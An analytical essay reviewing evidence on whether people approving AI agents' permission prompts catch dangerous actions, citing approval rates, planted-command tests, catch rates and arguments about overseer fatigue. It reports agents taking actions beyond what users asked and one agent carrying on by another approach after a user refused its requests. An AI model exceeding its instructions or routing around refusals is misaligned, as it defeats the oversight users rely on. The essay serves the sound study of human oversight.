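When an AI agent asks permission before each step, its user becomes an operator, usually while busy with something else. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier Anthropic post, put the figure at 93%. These rates do not show how many users are careless, because most commands are probably harmless. Users reject 39% of Claude's plans, which suggests that they read plans more closely than permission prompts, but they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because it is dangerous.

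The approval rate also leaves out actions that nobody reviewed. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information; some cases involved both. For instance, a prompt to run a program called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the program contains.

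*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish rather than growing trust. One interviewee refused several requests, and the agent carried on with a different approach. A log would record those refusals as successful interventions even if the agent then did the same damage another way, so testers should score the final outcome.

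Planted requests provide better evidence. Anthropic's testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). This was close to a first-failure test, because each person saw one such command without warning. The company had an interest in the outcome, because it published the result when it announced that an existing automated check would replace the prompts by default. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than ordinary users, but they knew someone was evaluating them. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the testers rejected.

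People did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), where an agent handled a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Thirty-four participants without software backgrounds approved or denied each of its 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Together, they approved 96 of the 238 actions that went beyond the request (40%) and 94% of the actions that the task required. The result depends partly on what counts as an error, because 30 of the 96 approvals were for a telephone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome. Excluding the call, participants approved 32% of the actions that went beyond the request.

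*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) varied how much information the approval prompt gave. Participants approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests with a conventional prompt and 29 of 120 with a display organised around the consequences of the action. They also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests with that display, but their sensitivity in telling the two apart still rose from about 1.3 to 1.8. Most of the improvement came from the additional facts. A plain chronological log with the same facts did nearly as well, and the difference between the two displays could be due to chance.

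| Test | Share of requests that people should reject | Catch rate | False-rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, coding commands | One per session | 14% | Not reported |
| Yan, approval of every action | 39% | 60% | 6% |
| *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, conventional prompt | 50% | 45% | 8% |
| *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, consequence display | 50% | 76% | 14% |

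The catch rate was by far the lowest where bad requests were rarest, as expected from the low-prevalence effect. The tests differed in so many other ways that this is only suggestive. But in ordinary work, far fewer than a third of requests are probably dangerous, so the catch rate is likely to be lower than the 60% or 76% found in the tests.

### Whether the job can be done

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They say that users have to pursue their own goals while judging a rapid stream of technical steps, grow tired of approving those steps, and with long use lose the skills they need to judge the system. They would keep oversight, but ask developers to build in pauses and displays that help users think, and employers to rotate staff, preserve their skills and teach them to recognise fatigue.

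*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) is a report for the research institute Data & Society, based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. It argues that users can intervene only if they know what the agent can do, can see what it is doing and have real control over it. Passi and Singh call users without these "liability sponges", because they take the blame for failures they could not have prevented. They add that better agents may be harder to oversee, because people become complacent when failures are rare. If so, a catch rate measured with this year's agent may overestimate the rate for a better agent next year.

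Himmelreich (2026), in *Humans Out of the Loop*, opposes human oversight as a general remedy. He argues that people mistake difficult cases for easy ones and so ignore an AI's advice when they most need it, and that they should therefore commit in advance to defer to it. The argument is strongest when the AI advises on questions it answers better than people do, and weaker when an agent exceeds its instructions, because the user may know better than any system what they meant to allow.

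Airport screening provides some evidence that people can do this kind of work. The screeners in Buser and colleagues' study had training, short stints and constant testing, and they found 79% of the items in covert tests. Those conditions don't guarantee good detection, since *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% among baggage screeners. Programmers who approve commands during another task usually have no such training, short stints or testing.

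An automated check could help people catch dangerous requests by reducing the number they have to review. Anthropic's check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in its experiment. In an earlier evaluation, it missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary ones. If an agent made 10,000 requests, 50 of them dangerous, and the check performed as it did in that evaluation, a person reviewing everything it blocked would see about 81 requests, about half of them dangerous. The check would let eight or nine dangerous requests through without anyone seeing them, which is why Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to infrastructure.

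But a shorter list does not ensure good decisions. In another condition of Yan's experiment, an automated reviewer showed participants only ten of the 18 actions, including all seven excessive ones. Participants still approved these seven 46% of the time. In a third condition, participants wrote their own rules in advance and mostly chose to be asked each time, then approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about. Participants in all three conditions reported having a lot of control, so their impressions would not have revealed the problem.

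The evidence against relying on people to approve every routine command is fairly strong, even allowing for Anthropic's interest in the result. The case for asking them to approve a few consequential actions is stronger, provided they have the relevant facts and enough time to read them. An organisation can use planted requests to find out whether this works for its own operators. If operators with good prompts and a reasonable workload still miss the pass mark, the organisation should stop counting their approval as a safeguard and restrict what the agent can do.
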